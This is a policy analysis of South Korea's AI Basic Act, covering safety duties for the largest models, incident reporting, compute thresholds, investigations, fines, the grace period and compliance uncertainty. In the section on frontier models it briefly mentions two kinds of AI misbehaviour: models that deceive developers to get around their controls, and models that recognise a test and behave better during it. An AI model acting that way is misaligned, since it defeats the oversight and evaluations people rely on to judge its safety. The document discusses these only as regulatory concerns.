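Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the science minister. To address the risk of hacking, for example, a developer might test whether its model can break into a simulated network, judge how serious misuse would be, add safeguards and then watch for attacks after release.

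Under these duties, the developer assesses its own model and doesn't need a licence to release it. The Korean safety institute has no guaranteed way to check the assessment before release. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something. He wants to get access through diplomacy and new rules.

Article 32 has applied since January 2026, but at the end of October the ministry still hadn't issued the notice meant to explain how to comply. The ministry's guidelines provide some of this explanation. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) summarises drafts of the guidelines, which covered when and how to count compute and what evidence to submit.

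BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to hold back the notice. A working group has been reviewing the Act since March, and BSA expects it to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion. Waiting would save companies from preparing twice, but it would also leave them under a binding duty for longer without a binding explanation of it.

### Reporting incidents

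Under the draft notice, an operator would have to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A second report, on the initial response, would follow within 7 days of the first, and a final one within 15 days. The final report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the harm and a plan to prevent a repeat.

BSA calls these deadlines too short. The British institute's July incident supports this complaint only for the 15-day limit. The institute could have sent a short first report within a day, but it was still unsure of the cause in October, so a report due in 15 days would often contain a guess. BSA proposes a final report "as soon as practicable", which sets no deadline. A fixed date that the ministry can extend would be better.

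The draft also leaves unclear what counts as an incident. It covers cases in which a risk becomes reality through a malfunction or similar cause, and it defines risk to include infringements of basic rights. The Korean constitution protects honour and privacy as basic rights, so a chatbot's false statement about one person might be reportable. BSA would limit reports to specified harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

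That would be clearer, but it would leave out near misses. The July incident caused no known harm, yet a regulator would surely want to hear about it. California's law, which BSA cites as a model of precision, covers some near misses. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

### Models that someone else has modified

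The draft notice also applies to a business that brings a model into the category through a "substantial modification". BSA objects that a company could fine-tune a model just below the threshold and become responsible for the model's whole history, including training data the company has never seen. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32.

Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to cause this. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens adds about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.0024% of the threshold. The problem can arise when a company further trains an open-weight model on a large scale. If it trained the first model in the table on another 12 trillion tokens, the total would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the company had supplied less than a third of the compute.

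BSA wants such a company to be responsible only for the risks its own changes create. Then nobody would have to assess the rest of the model. A law could fairly require the company to test the finished model, which it can do without the original training data, and excuse it from documenting decisions it didn't make.

### Which models are covered

When the Act took effect, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the threshold would cover only a very limited set of advanced models. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* predicted that very few models would ever qualify. That looks doubtful in the long term, because a fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as companies buy more and better chips.

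The most likely candidates in late 2026 are the largest models from American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies with large-scale advanced AI to check their compliance before launching in Korea. It is hard for outsiders to be more definite because companies often keep their parameter and token counts secret, and the ministry must judge whether the other two conditions are met.

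Korean models are less likely to be covered by Article 32. The government is giving processors and data to four teams to build national foundation models, and is reducing the number of teams every six months until 2027. In August 2026 the ministry announced that the research group Epoch AI had listed all four teams' latest models as "notable", according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). A model can be notable without having reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The Korean safety institute has carried out safety evaluations for this project, so a Korean model can get a state safety test even if Article 32 doesn't cover it.

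It is also unclear whether any developer has yet reported under Article 32. The results go to the minister, so a company could have filed them without the public knowing.

### The EU's lower threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Korean threshold. All three models in the table would exceed the EU threshold, while only one reaches the Korean one. Under the EU Act, the developers of all three would have to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

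The EU has rules based on a technical threshold as well as rules based on how people use AI, though Asia News Network contrasts Korea's threshold with the EU's focus on use. The more important difference is that only the EU can extend its duties for the largest models to a model below the threshold, which the Commission can designate because of its abilities or reach. Both systems allow exceptions above the threshold. In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and in Korea, a model must also meet extra conditions before the duties apply.

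### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Critics argue that the link between compute and danger is weakening. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by late 2024, a query to a model of a given ability cost less than 1/280 of what it had two years earlier. This is the price of running models, not training them, and cheaper chips and competition may explain part of the drop. But prices also fall when smaller models match older, larger ones, and a fixed compute threshold misses these smaller models.

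DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024. At the peak speed of ABCI 3.0's chips, that would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Korean threshold. By mid-2026, leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a covered model could therefore appear within a year in one that isn't covered, possibly with open weights.

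Training compute also does not include the computing power a model uses while people are using it, and the British tests showed that this can raise its performance. ITIF concludes that compute thresholds and similar reporting rules give companies more paperwork without making them more accountable.

Defenders of a compute threshold can accept most of these criticisms and still want one. The threshold determines who must look for danger, and a rough filter is good enough for that if it catches the models at the frontier, where new abilities tend to appear first. It can also be applied early and at almost no cost. Testing what an agent can do is slower, and Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that such tests are increasingly expensive because they involve long tasks and repeated runs. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, but they can't change how much compute was used to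 train them.

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold by ability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of ability, according to Financial News. President Trump opposed the idea, citing competition with China. Ability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but someone has to measure it, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason to find that it falls just short of the threshold.

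Compute is a sensible way to decide which developers must test their models and report, as the defenders argue. But a smaller model should not be exempt once tests have shown that it is dangerous, and the Korean decree has no way to cover such a model.

### The bill to designate high-risk models

Kim Seong-won's August 2026 bill, which would let the state designate high-risk models directly, could fill this gap. According to 안, the sponsors argue that high-performance models have made new threats real, while the current Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats. This understates the role of Article 32, which already deals with the largest models separately. The sponsors' argument is stronger for models that Article 32 doesn't cover.

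Designation could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, or a specialised one that helps design pathogens. However, designation is harder for developers to predict than compute. They can estimate compute before spending any money, but they might learn only after launch that the state considers their model dangerous. If the model has open weights, it would then be too late to recall the copies.

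Another bill, introduced on 25 June by the ruling-party member Kim Hyun and 11 colleagues, would make businesses set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This rule depends on what the agent is allowed to do, so it could apply to a model of any size. It would do little about someone who downloads a dangerous model and deliberately gives it every permission. A power to designate the model before its weights are public would matter most in that case.

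## Investigations, fines and the grace period

South Korea's science ministry can investigate a suspected breach of the AI Basic Act, order the company to stop or correct it, and fine a company that ignores the order. For two kinds of breach, the ministry can fine a company without giving an order first. Fines can't exceed 30 million won. Most of this enforcement is on hold during a grace period that began when the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and lasts at least a year.

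### From a complaint to a fine

Under Article 40, the ministry can open an investigation when it receives a complaint or report, or when the minister discovers or suspects a breach, according to Shin & Kim. Investigations can cover three groups of duties: telling users about AI and marking its output, safety measures for the largest models, and the measures for high-impact AI. For example, a woman might complain to the ministry after finding a realistic video of herself talking, which an app made from a photograph and the company running it left without a visible mark.

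Officials can visit the company, make it hand over data and examine its business records, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. If they confirm the breach, the ministry can order the company to stop and correct it, in this case by marking the videos. A company that obeys the order pays no fine for the missing marks.

The result would be different if the company had also failed to tell users in advance that the app runs on generative AI. Chambers lists three grounds for a fine under Article 43(1): failing to give advance notice, failing to name a domestic representative, and disobeying an order.

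| Breach | When the ministry can fine the company |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses high-impact or generative AI (Article 31) | At once |
| No domestic representative (36) | At once |
| Unmarked AI output, including realistic fakes (31) | After it ignores an order |
| Missing safety measures for the largest models (32) | After it ignores an order |
| Missing measures for high-impact AI, such as human oversight (34) | After it ignores an order |
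| No impact assessment (35) | Not at all, because operators only have to try |

This arrangement doesn't match the penalty to the seriousness of the breach. A company can be fined immediately for leaving a notice out of its app, while one that sells a hiring tool with no human oversight gets a chance to correct the problem first. This is probably because a missing notice is easy to prove, whereas officials have to judge whether oversight is good enough.

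Published accounts agree on the maximum fine in won, though their dollar figures range from about $20,000 to $21,000. They differ more on the grounds for a fine. Lee includes refusing an inspection, but Chambers doesn't. If Chambers' list is complete, a company could refuse an inspection without risking an immediate fine under the Act, and the ministry might then struggle to prove the breach it needs to issue an order.

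Companies worried about these powers well before the Act took effect. In April 2025, the government promised that the decree would include exceptions to investigations, and companies asked for clear criteria, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

The ministry can also order a company to suspend what it is doing, which could cost far more than the fine. It must first find a breach, so it cannot switch off a system just because the system is dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven. It also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped an informational harm, a category that would include the fake video,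 what was missing was mostly legal or institutional, not technical. The percentages are approximate because two language models classified the incidents, but they suggest that the power to order a suspension is worth having.

### Foreign companies and the domestic representative

The Act covers activity abroad that affects Korea's market or users, but Korean officials can't easily inspect an office in California. Article 36 therefore requires large AI business operators with no address or office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the ministry. The representative submits the safety results for the largest models, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its measures for high-impact AI.

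A company needs a representative if it meets any of the decree's thresholds for total revenue, AI-service revenue or daily users in Korea. Total revenue includes sales unrelated to AI, so a large foreign retailer could need a representative for a small AI service.

Sangchul Park describes the fourth trigger as a previous fine under the Act, while the International Trade Administration describes it more narrowly, as a fine for disobeying an order. Either version could apply to a small company that has been fined, but neither will have much effect while the ministry is holding back fines.

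It is unclear which companies have appointed a representative. Companies report these appointments to the ministry, so outsiders may not hear about them, and a company with a Korean office doesn't need a representative.

Korea's experience with data protection suggests that the Article 36 duty to appoint a local representative could become a formality. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that foreign companies could name unrelated third parties as their agents under the data protection law, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance. A 2025 amendment required companies with a Korean unit to appoint that unit as their agent and supervise it. That solution wouldn't work for Article 36, which applies only to companies without a Korean office. The ministry would have to check that the representative can get documents and answers from the company.

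American industry has objected more to other parts of the Act than to the representative requirement. Park lists six requests that BSA made in October 2025, none of them about the representative. One was for the government to clarify how its investigatory powers will work. Park adds that the government considered such views carefully because of its alliance with the United States and the risk of a dispute over trade barriers. The International Trade Administration simply advises American companies to set up a credible local contact where the Act requires one.

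### What the grace period suspends

The grace period is a ministry policy, not a provision of the Act, and its scope widened as the Act's start date approached. In July 2025 Bae Kyung-hoon, then the nominee for science minister, supported revising the Act to suspend fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). By 29 October he was minister and was considering pausing investigations too, to help start-ups (Asia Business Daily, *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*). The Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period for fines in November, and by January 2026 the policy also covered investigations. According to Shin & Kim, the pause includes corrective orders as well.

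The ministry still investigates exceptional cases, which Digital Today lists as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation. The International Trade Administration says the exception also applies to fines, so a company that causes serious harm could still be fined this year.

"Human rights violations" could be a large exception. High-impact AI is partly defined by its effect on basic rights, so a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women might qualify. The ministry decides which cases are serious enough, and a victim may struggle to show how serious a case is before anyone has investigated it.

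The duties still apply during the grace period. Its first year ends on 21 January 2027, but the ministry promised "at least" a year, so enforcement may start later. Once it starts, the ministry could fine a company whose service still lacks an advance notice.

Unlike Korea, the EU postponed the duties themselves for hiring tools and similar AI until December 2027, as Lee Kwang-wook explains. In Korea, the seller of a hiring tool already has similar duties, but the ministry normally won't punish a seller that neglects them.

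### Does a duty without a fine still bind?

A company that ignores its duties during the grace period is still breaking the law, but it may reasonably expect the ministry to do nothing. Even the maximum fine would be small for a large company. For one with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, it would be 0.003% of that revenue. The EU's highest fine, 7% of worldwide turnover, would be at least 70 billion won for the same company, more than 2,300 times the Korean maximum.

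Other pressures therefore matter more, and the most important could be a claim for damages. Despite the ministry's policy, the woman in the fake video could still sue under the general law and point to the missing mark as evidence that the company was careless. A court would decide how much that counts. A rejected job applicant would find it harder to win, since she would have to know that AI had scored her and show that she was rejected because of the score.

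The general law may also be poorly suited to AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023) records a separate bill on AI liability from February 2023, and the parliamentary researcher Jeong Jun-hwa was still asking for clearer rules on redress in November 2026. Companies can't ignore the risk of a lawsuit, but they have little way to estimate what one would cost.

Public purchasing creates weaker pressure to comply, because public bodies give priority to high-impact AI that has had an impact assessment, whether or not it complies with the rest of the Act.

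Reputational pressure is harder to measure. The Act's help desk, run by a software industry association, has received more than 1,000 enquiries, according to Electronic Times' *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* (2026). This suggests that many companies care about the duties even while fines are on hold, although some may have been hoping to hear that the Act doesn't apply to them. Japan relies on reputational pressure permanently because its AI law has no penalties.

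These pressures work best on companies that are visible, have public customers or could be sued by a well-informed plaintiff. They do little about an obscure app whose users don't know its obligations to them. Such cases need an investigation, so the pause in investigations probably weakens the Act more than the pause in fines.

### Should the government extend the grace period?

On 9 December 2026, six weeks before the end of the first year, the government still hadn't decided whether to extend the grace period. Digital Today reported that the ministry's research group on improving the Act has more than 40 experts from academic bodies, industry, civic groups and the presidential council. After about eight months, the group had a draft that would clarify terms such as "developer", "deployer" and "user" and keep regulation to a minimum. Electronic Times reported that an extension was not on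 the group's agenda but that the government needed to consider one.

The request came from the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers. On 8 December it announced 169 proposals for regulatory reform, including a longer grace period. It argued that the transparency standards are unclear and the notice on high-impact AI is unfinished, so the government should settle the rules before punishing anyone. According to Electronic Times' *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026), an AI developer quoted in the federation's report feared having to rebuild systems designed around provisional standards. The research group's plans support this argument, because new definitions could change which duties a company has.

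Start-ups have an additional argument, since few can afford a legal department. In a survey presented at the National Assembly in January 2026, only 2% of 101 start-ups had a plan and were preparing for the Act. The survey is good evidence that start-ups weren't ready when the Act took effect, but it doesn't cover what they have done in the year since. If most are still unprepared, a second year without enforcement might not change much.

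Hwang Jeong-a, the ruling-party member behind the failed bill to delay the Act, asked in October 2025 for three years without investigations or fines for start-ups. She also proposed a period for correcting a breach before any fine, according to Asia Business Daily. The Act already provides this for most breaches, because the ministry must issue an order before it can impose a fine. The correction period would mainly affect companies that fail to give notice or appoint a representative.

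Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed the first delay, and their reasons apply even more to a second. In September 2025 the commission urged the speaker of the Assembly to be careful about postponing enforcement. *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) reports that in November civic groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry replied that the regulation would harm competitiveness. The day after the Act took effect, four groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. They want bans on some uses of AI, as in the EU, so they would see an extension as further weakening a law that is already too weak.

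The research group gave the lack of notable problems with AI services as one reason to keep regulation light. This is weak evidence while investigations are on hold, because the ministry has largely stopped using its main tool for finding problems. If investigations are delayed further, the same argument could look stronger each year even though no one has checked for problems.

The employers are right that a company shouldn't be fined for misreading a standard the ministry hasn't finished. But the two breaches that lead to an immediate fine are among the easiest to avoid, since a company can usually tell whether it has posted a notice or appointed a representative. For high-impact AI, the ministry would order a company to make specific corrections before the company risked a fine. The ministry could therefore resume investigations and orders in January 2027, fine companies that fail to post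 a notice or appoint a representative, and delay other fines until it has issued its remaining notices. It could also give start-ups extra time to comply with an order. Companies would get most of the protection they are asking for, and the ministry could investigate the complaint from the woman in the fake video.

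## The argument that the laws leave businesses unsure what to do

Korean employers want a longer grace period because, they argue, companies still can't tell what the AI Basic Act requires. Their request reflects a broader objection to framework statutes, which leave much of the detail to later rules. The result can be compliance uncertainty, where a business can't tell in advance whether a legal duty applies to it or what would satisfy that duty. Critics conclude that such a law does more harm than good, but this follows only if four premises are true:

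1. The text leaves it unclear who must do what.
2. A business can't settle the question in advance at a reasonable cost.
3. The doubt makes companies delay products, withdraw them or do more than the law requires.
4. The resulting loss is greater than the protection that people gain.

The argument depends on all four claims. For example, if a company could find out what a vague duty requires with one free phone call, the vagueness would do little damage.

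### How unclear are the duties?

조 reports that the Act's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, eight months after the Act took effect.

| Subject | Online enquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | 212 | 46% |
| Whether a system is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

These enquiries come from companies that chose to ask, so they can't show what share of Korean companies are unsure of their duties. A company that has never heard of the Act doesn't contact the desk, and one with a good lawyer may not need to. The figures also don't show whether companies ask because the law is unclear or because they haven't read it. Someone who asks where to put the label on a video, for example, may just want a quick answer that is already in the guidelines.

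The transparency duties may have drawn more enquiries than high-impact AI (212 against 117) because they cover more companies, so the count doesn't show that they are the least clear part of the Act. They apply to any service that runs on generative AI, from a shop's chatbot to a game, while high-impact AI is limited to certain fields. If far fewer companies work in those fields, the 117 enquiries could reflect more doubt per company than the 212. The desk could help settle this by publishing how often it could give a definite answer and how often the same company had to ask again. For now, the figures mainly show which duties companies ask about, even with detailed guidelines available.

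The wording of the Act is better evidence. The most basic doubt is who counts as an AI business operator. For example, it is unclear whether a bank that builds its own loan model is one. Before the decree was final, CCIA (2025) complained that the Act and the draft decree used the term too broadly and inconsistently. It also wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of a product, not a company that builds someone else's AI into its own service.

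Businesses can also be unsure which software the Act covers. It defines an AI system partly by its "autonomy and adaptability", and ITIF argues that these words have no clear technical meaning and could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. The definition of generative AI covers AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The Federation of Korean Industries fears that this includes tools that only predict a score, according to Busan Ilbo. The federation also points out that the guidelines exempt AI used as a research tool from the high-impact duties, but leave drug companies unsure whether this covers software that searches for new drugs or predicts whether they are toxic.

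Even lawyers who advise companies on the Act are cautious about what counts as high-impact. Lee Geun-woo, in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), warns that AI used to decide on promotions or insurance applications could qualify, because the Act mentions hiring and loan assessments only as examples. Kang Ji-won raised similar doubts at the November seminar. In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues introduced a bill to settle part of this question. 안 reports that the bill would make AI high-impact if it significantly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management. The Act therefore appears to leave unclear whether such uses are high-impact.

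Other duties are much clearer. A shop can look up in the guidelines where its chatbot should display a notice, and a foreign company can compare its revenue with the thresholds for appointing a local representative. Some hiring tools are easy to classify too. Lee Geun-woo contrasts software that corrects spelling in a CV with software that scores and ranks applicants.

Companies are also unsure what to do because the rules are unfinished, and a company that follows today's guidelines correctly could still have to rebuild its system next year. Seoul Shinmun reported in September 2026 that the ministry was revising its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on the duties that follow. It aims to finish in January 2027 and to publish them by the middle of the year at the latest, partly to reduce confusion in medicine and transport. The ministry's research group also wants to change some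 of the Act's basic terms. Some bills introduced by members of the Assembly would relax the duty to mark AI output, while Jeon's would widen the high-impact category.

The first premise is therefore true of the provisions that determine which companies and systems the Act covers. It is much weaker for the duties of an ordinary chatbot service, where the unsettled points are mostly practical details.

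### What it costs to get an answer

A company unsure of its duties can seek answers from several sources, which differ in cost and in how safely the company can rely on them.

| Source of an answer | Main cost | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry guidelines | Staff time | The ministry's current interpretation, which doesn't bind a court |
| Help desk | Staff time; the advice is free | An explanation, but no decision on whether a system is high-impact |
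| Law firm | Fees | An opinion on the company's own product, which doesn't bind the ministry |
| Official confirmation | Paperwork and up to about 100 days | The ministry's decision on whether a system is high-impact |

Whichever source it uses, a company first has to establish how it uses AI. Lee Kwang-wook advises companies to make an "AI map", a list of every AI system they use that records each system's supplier, purpose, data, influence on decisions and any human review. This takes time, but some of the doubt that companies blame on the Act may be doubt about what their own departments are doing. A clearer statute wouldn't help a company that doesn't know its personnel office has started ranking applicants with AI.

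The ministry's online form for confirmation requests, which opened when the Act took effect, tells companies to review their systems first and apply only if they still need official confirmation. According to Lee Geun-woo, a company that decides its system is not high-impact should write down why, since it may later have to prove that it did the review. This is a reasonable burden for a hiring tool, but more of a nuisance for a start-up with a dozen small features, each of which needs its own explanation.

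The best test of the procedure would be how many confirmation requests the ministry receives and how long it takes to answer them. Lee Geun-woo's column on how to apply gives neither figure, but it warns that a reply takes considerable time and that companies should allow for this in their launch schedules. The ministry should publish both figures, because a company deciding whether to apply needs to know how long the wait usually is.

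The system appears to be short of staff. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, handles much of the practical work on high-impact AI. *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026) reports that all eight NIA employees who do this work also have other duties, and that the agency's plan sets the share of high-impact AI work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight employees amount to about 2.4 full-time posts. They are supposed to guide companies, support impact assessments and help prepare a system of checks. Kim Seon-min, the Assembly member who obtained the figures, called for a dedicated team, and the head of the agency promised to consider hiring more people.

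More staff wouldn't fix the procedure's narrow scope. An official confirmation covers only whether a system is high-impact, but the largest group of enquiries to the help desk concerned transparency. Article 33 also lets only operators ask for confirmation, so a bank that doubts whether it is an operator would seem to concede that it is one by applying. Like anyone in Korea, the bank can ask a ministry to interpret a law that the ministry administers, but the AI Basic Act has no special procedure for asking whether a business is an operator.

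Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, doesn't think advice from the ministry is enough. He told 조 that what counts as a "significant" effect can depend on a person's point of view. Because this condition determines who has legal duties, he wants the criteria set in the Act or another binding legal instrument, such as a decree, rather than in a ministry notice.

Sun is right that companies can rely more safely on binding text than on a guideline that the ministry can rewrite alone. But binding rules can also be vague. The enforcement decree already binds companies, yet it lists factors for judging high-impact AI without explaining how to weigh them. Moving the same vague words from a guideline to a statute would make them harder to improve.

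It would probably be best for the decree to set the tests for who is covered and for the guidelines to give worked examples. For instance, the decree could specify that a score counts as significant if an employer uses it to decide which applications a person will read. The guidelines could show how this applies to different products. Companies would know which part was stable, and the ministry could still add examples quickly.

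The second premise therefore holds for a company with a borderline product or an unclear status, especially if it has no legal department, but not for most companies that only need to know where to put a notice.

### What companies fear and what they do

There is much less evidence about companies' behaviour than about their complaints. Electronic Times reports that in the January 2026 survey of 101 start-ups, only 2% said they had "drawn up a response plan and were preparing".

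About two of the 101 companies were prepared. Even if the 101 were a random sample, the true share among Korean start-ups could be as high as 7%, which would still leave most of them unprepared.

However, the result doesn't support the claim that companies delay, withdraw or over-comply. A start-up with no plan may have kept selling its product as before, or it may have decided, correctly or not, that the Act didn't apply to it. The survey is more consistent with companies doing too little to comply than too much.

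The evidence on larger companies comes mainly from requests to the government. The Federation of Korean Industries based its 19 proposals on its members' opinions, and the Korea Enterprises Federation quoted an AI developer who feared having to rebuild systems. These sources help show which provisions cause trouble, because the companies know their own products. But both federations want lighter or later enforcement, so they have a reason to emphasize possible losses. The published accounts of their proposals describe burdens and risks but don't identify a product that a company delayed or cancelled.

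Some complaints about uncertainty are really about differences between countries' laws. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports a warning from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that rules which differ from country to country discourage companies from investing in AI. AWS sells the same services in many countries, so these differences cost it money even when every rule is clear. It also praised Korea for concentrating on guidance over penalties in the Act's first year, which suggests that it does not find the Act unworkable.

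Kang's report that companies are considering a "medium-risk" category is one of a few observations of how companies actually behave. A critic could call this over-compliance, since the Act has no such category, but it may equally be ordinary good management by companies that don't want to harm their customers. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang told companies not to put off risk management just because the legal criteria are unclear.

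Companies are also still launching AI agents, one of the areas where the Act gives the least guidance. Electronic Times mentions several new agent services in December 2026, including one called "AI for Everyone" that was due to start on 15 December. The lack of rules on agents hasn't stopped every company, but it is unclear how many more services would have launched under a clearer law.

Meta is a better example of a company holding back a product. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it wouldn't release a new AI model in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". But Meta's concern was about using Europeans' data for training under data protection law, not about the EU AI Act. Companies can also use announcements like this to put pressure on regulators, so the stated reason may not be the whole explanation.

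Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing what companies did before and after a law took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) did this for the EU's data protection law, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. This is good evidence that regulation can change what companies offer, but the study measured the effect of the whole law, not just its unclear parts. The law also allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, so its effects are a poor guide to those of an Act with a maximum fine of about $20,000.

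A Korean study could compare launches of products in the high-impact fields with launches of similar products outside them, before and after January 2026. For example, it could count new hiring tools and new translation tools, since hiring is a high-impact field and translation isn't. But the grace period has removed most of the penalties, so if launches didn't fall in 2026, this might only mean that companies weren't worried yet.

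### Why small fines may lead to too little compliance

How people respond to unclear laws is less obvious than the third premise suggests. In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), John Calfee and Richard Craswell describe two opposing effects. A company that isn't sure what the law requires can reduce its risk of punishment by taking extra care, which encourages over-compliance. But if a careful company might be punished anyway and a careless one might escape, taking care has less benefit, which encourages under-compliance.

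Whether a company waits for certainty depends partly on the size and likelihood of the penalty. In Korea, the fines alone give companies little reason to wait. If the seller of a hiring tool postponed its launch for 100 days to get an official confirmation, and the tool would have earned 9 million won (about $6,000) in profit a month, the delay would cost 30 million won, equal to the highest fine under the Act. A seller that considered only fines would launch at once if its product were more profitable than that. The ministry could fine the seller immediately if the tool had no advance notice, but could fine it for missing measures such as human oversight only after it ignored an order.

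Real companies also consider consequences other than fines. The ministry can order a company to suspend a service, a customer may refuse to buy a product whose status is uncertain, and a late change to a system can cost far more than a fine. These risks matter most to large companies with reputations and public customers, so an unclear law could make a big bank too cautious while making the maker of an obscure app careless. The third premise covers delay, withdrawal and over-compliance, but not under-compliance, which the survey suggests may be more common among start-ups.

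The consequences of breaching a duty matter as much as its wording. Japan's duty to cooperate with government measures is at least as vague as anything in the Korean Act, but it carries no fine, so a Japanese company has less reason to pay a lawyer to find out what cooperation means. Korea's position is more awkward because its duties are specific enough to require compliance work but in places too vague for a company to know when that work is finished.

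On present evidence, the third premise is plausible for some companies but unproven for companies in general. It could become more convincing once the ministry resumes enforcement.

### When is it worth writing precise rules?

Even if uncertainty causes losses, lawmakers have to weigh them against the cost of removing it. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, gave the standard economic account in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive speed", leaves that decision until someone applies the standard to a case.

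Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to gather information and settle the details first. Standards cost more to apply, because each driver, police officer and judge has to work out what they mean. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the law. A rule is the better choice if:

number of uses × saving per use > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose, hypothetically, that writing precise criteria for hiring tools would cost the ministry an extra 2 billion won and save companies 5 million won on each product review. The savings would cover the extra cost after 400 reviews. Similar criteria wouldn't be worth writing for an unusual medical device that only three companies make.

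This suggests that Korea should use precise rules where many companies face nearly the same question, such as how to place a notice in a chatbot or whether a tool that ranks job applicants is high-impact. Broad standards suit uses that are rare or that lawmakers don't yet understand well, such as new kinds of AI agent. The Act's mix of rules and standards is therefore defensible in principle, but the Act is too vague about some common products.

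Kaplow also points out that a standard can become more like a rule over time. When a court decides that driving at 70 on a certain road is excessive, later drivers know more about how fast is too fast. "Significant impact" could become clearer in the same way if the ministry investigated companies and explained its decisions. But during the grace period, which is meant to protect companies from uncertainty, the ministry investigates only in exceptional cases, and this slows one of the processes that would reduce the uncertainty.

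A precise rule can still be a bad one. The compute threshold for the largest models is one of the clearest numbers in the Act's rules, but it leaves out a small model that is unusually good at hacking. Kaplow's comparison is about the cheapest way to give the law its content, which isn't enough on its own to decide how much protection people should have.

### Who else loses when the law is unclear?

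The fourth premise implies that any loss to companies is necessary to keep everyone else safe. Civic groups can reply that the same gaps also harm the people the Act is meant to protect. For example, an applicant rejected by the bank's loan model may never find out that AI made the decision. She also faces uncertainty, and is much less able than the bank to pay a lawyer to resolve it.

This reply is strong because an unclear duty can be expensive for a careful company, which prepares for the strictest reading, and useless to an applicant whose bank prefers the most lenient one. Clarifying the law could both reduce the company's costs and increase the applicant's protection. Choi Kyoungjin's remark to Financial News that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation fits a call for clearer duties better than a call for fewer duties.

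The reply has limits, because clarity doesn't always help both sides. The Assembly could make the bank's position clear either by exempting all AI that companies build for their own use or by covering all such AI that affects customers. The bank could plan with confidence under either version, but only the second would guarantee the applicant any notice. Companies and civic groups can therefore agree that the definition needs work and still disagree about what it should cover.

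Nobody yet has the data to show that the Act's losses exceed its benefits. There is little evidence on delayed products, and nobody has reliably counted the harms that notices, human oversight or risk plans have prevented. Most of the benefits also depend on enforcement that has hardly begun. The argument is therefore a good reason to clarify the Act, but it doesn't show that Korea would be better off without the duties.

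### Comparing the proposed remedies

The proposals for reform deal with different kinds of uncertainty, and some would replace one kind with another.

| Remedy | Main supporter | Doubt it would reduce | New or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of an AI system | ITIF | Whether ordinary software is covered | Simple but harmful systems could escape |
| Binding criteria for high-impact AI | Sun Ji-won | Whether a ministry's view will change | Slower to correct |
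| Outcome-based duties | ITIF | What is enough to comply | Results may be unknown before launch |
| Testing after release | ITIF | How systems perform in practice | Comes too late for a launch decision |
| Assessing new rules in advance | Jeong Jun-hwa | Whether more duties are on the way | Leaves existing gaps in place |
| Clearer roles for each business | Ministry's research group | Who owes which duty | Depends on where the lines fall |

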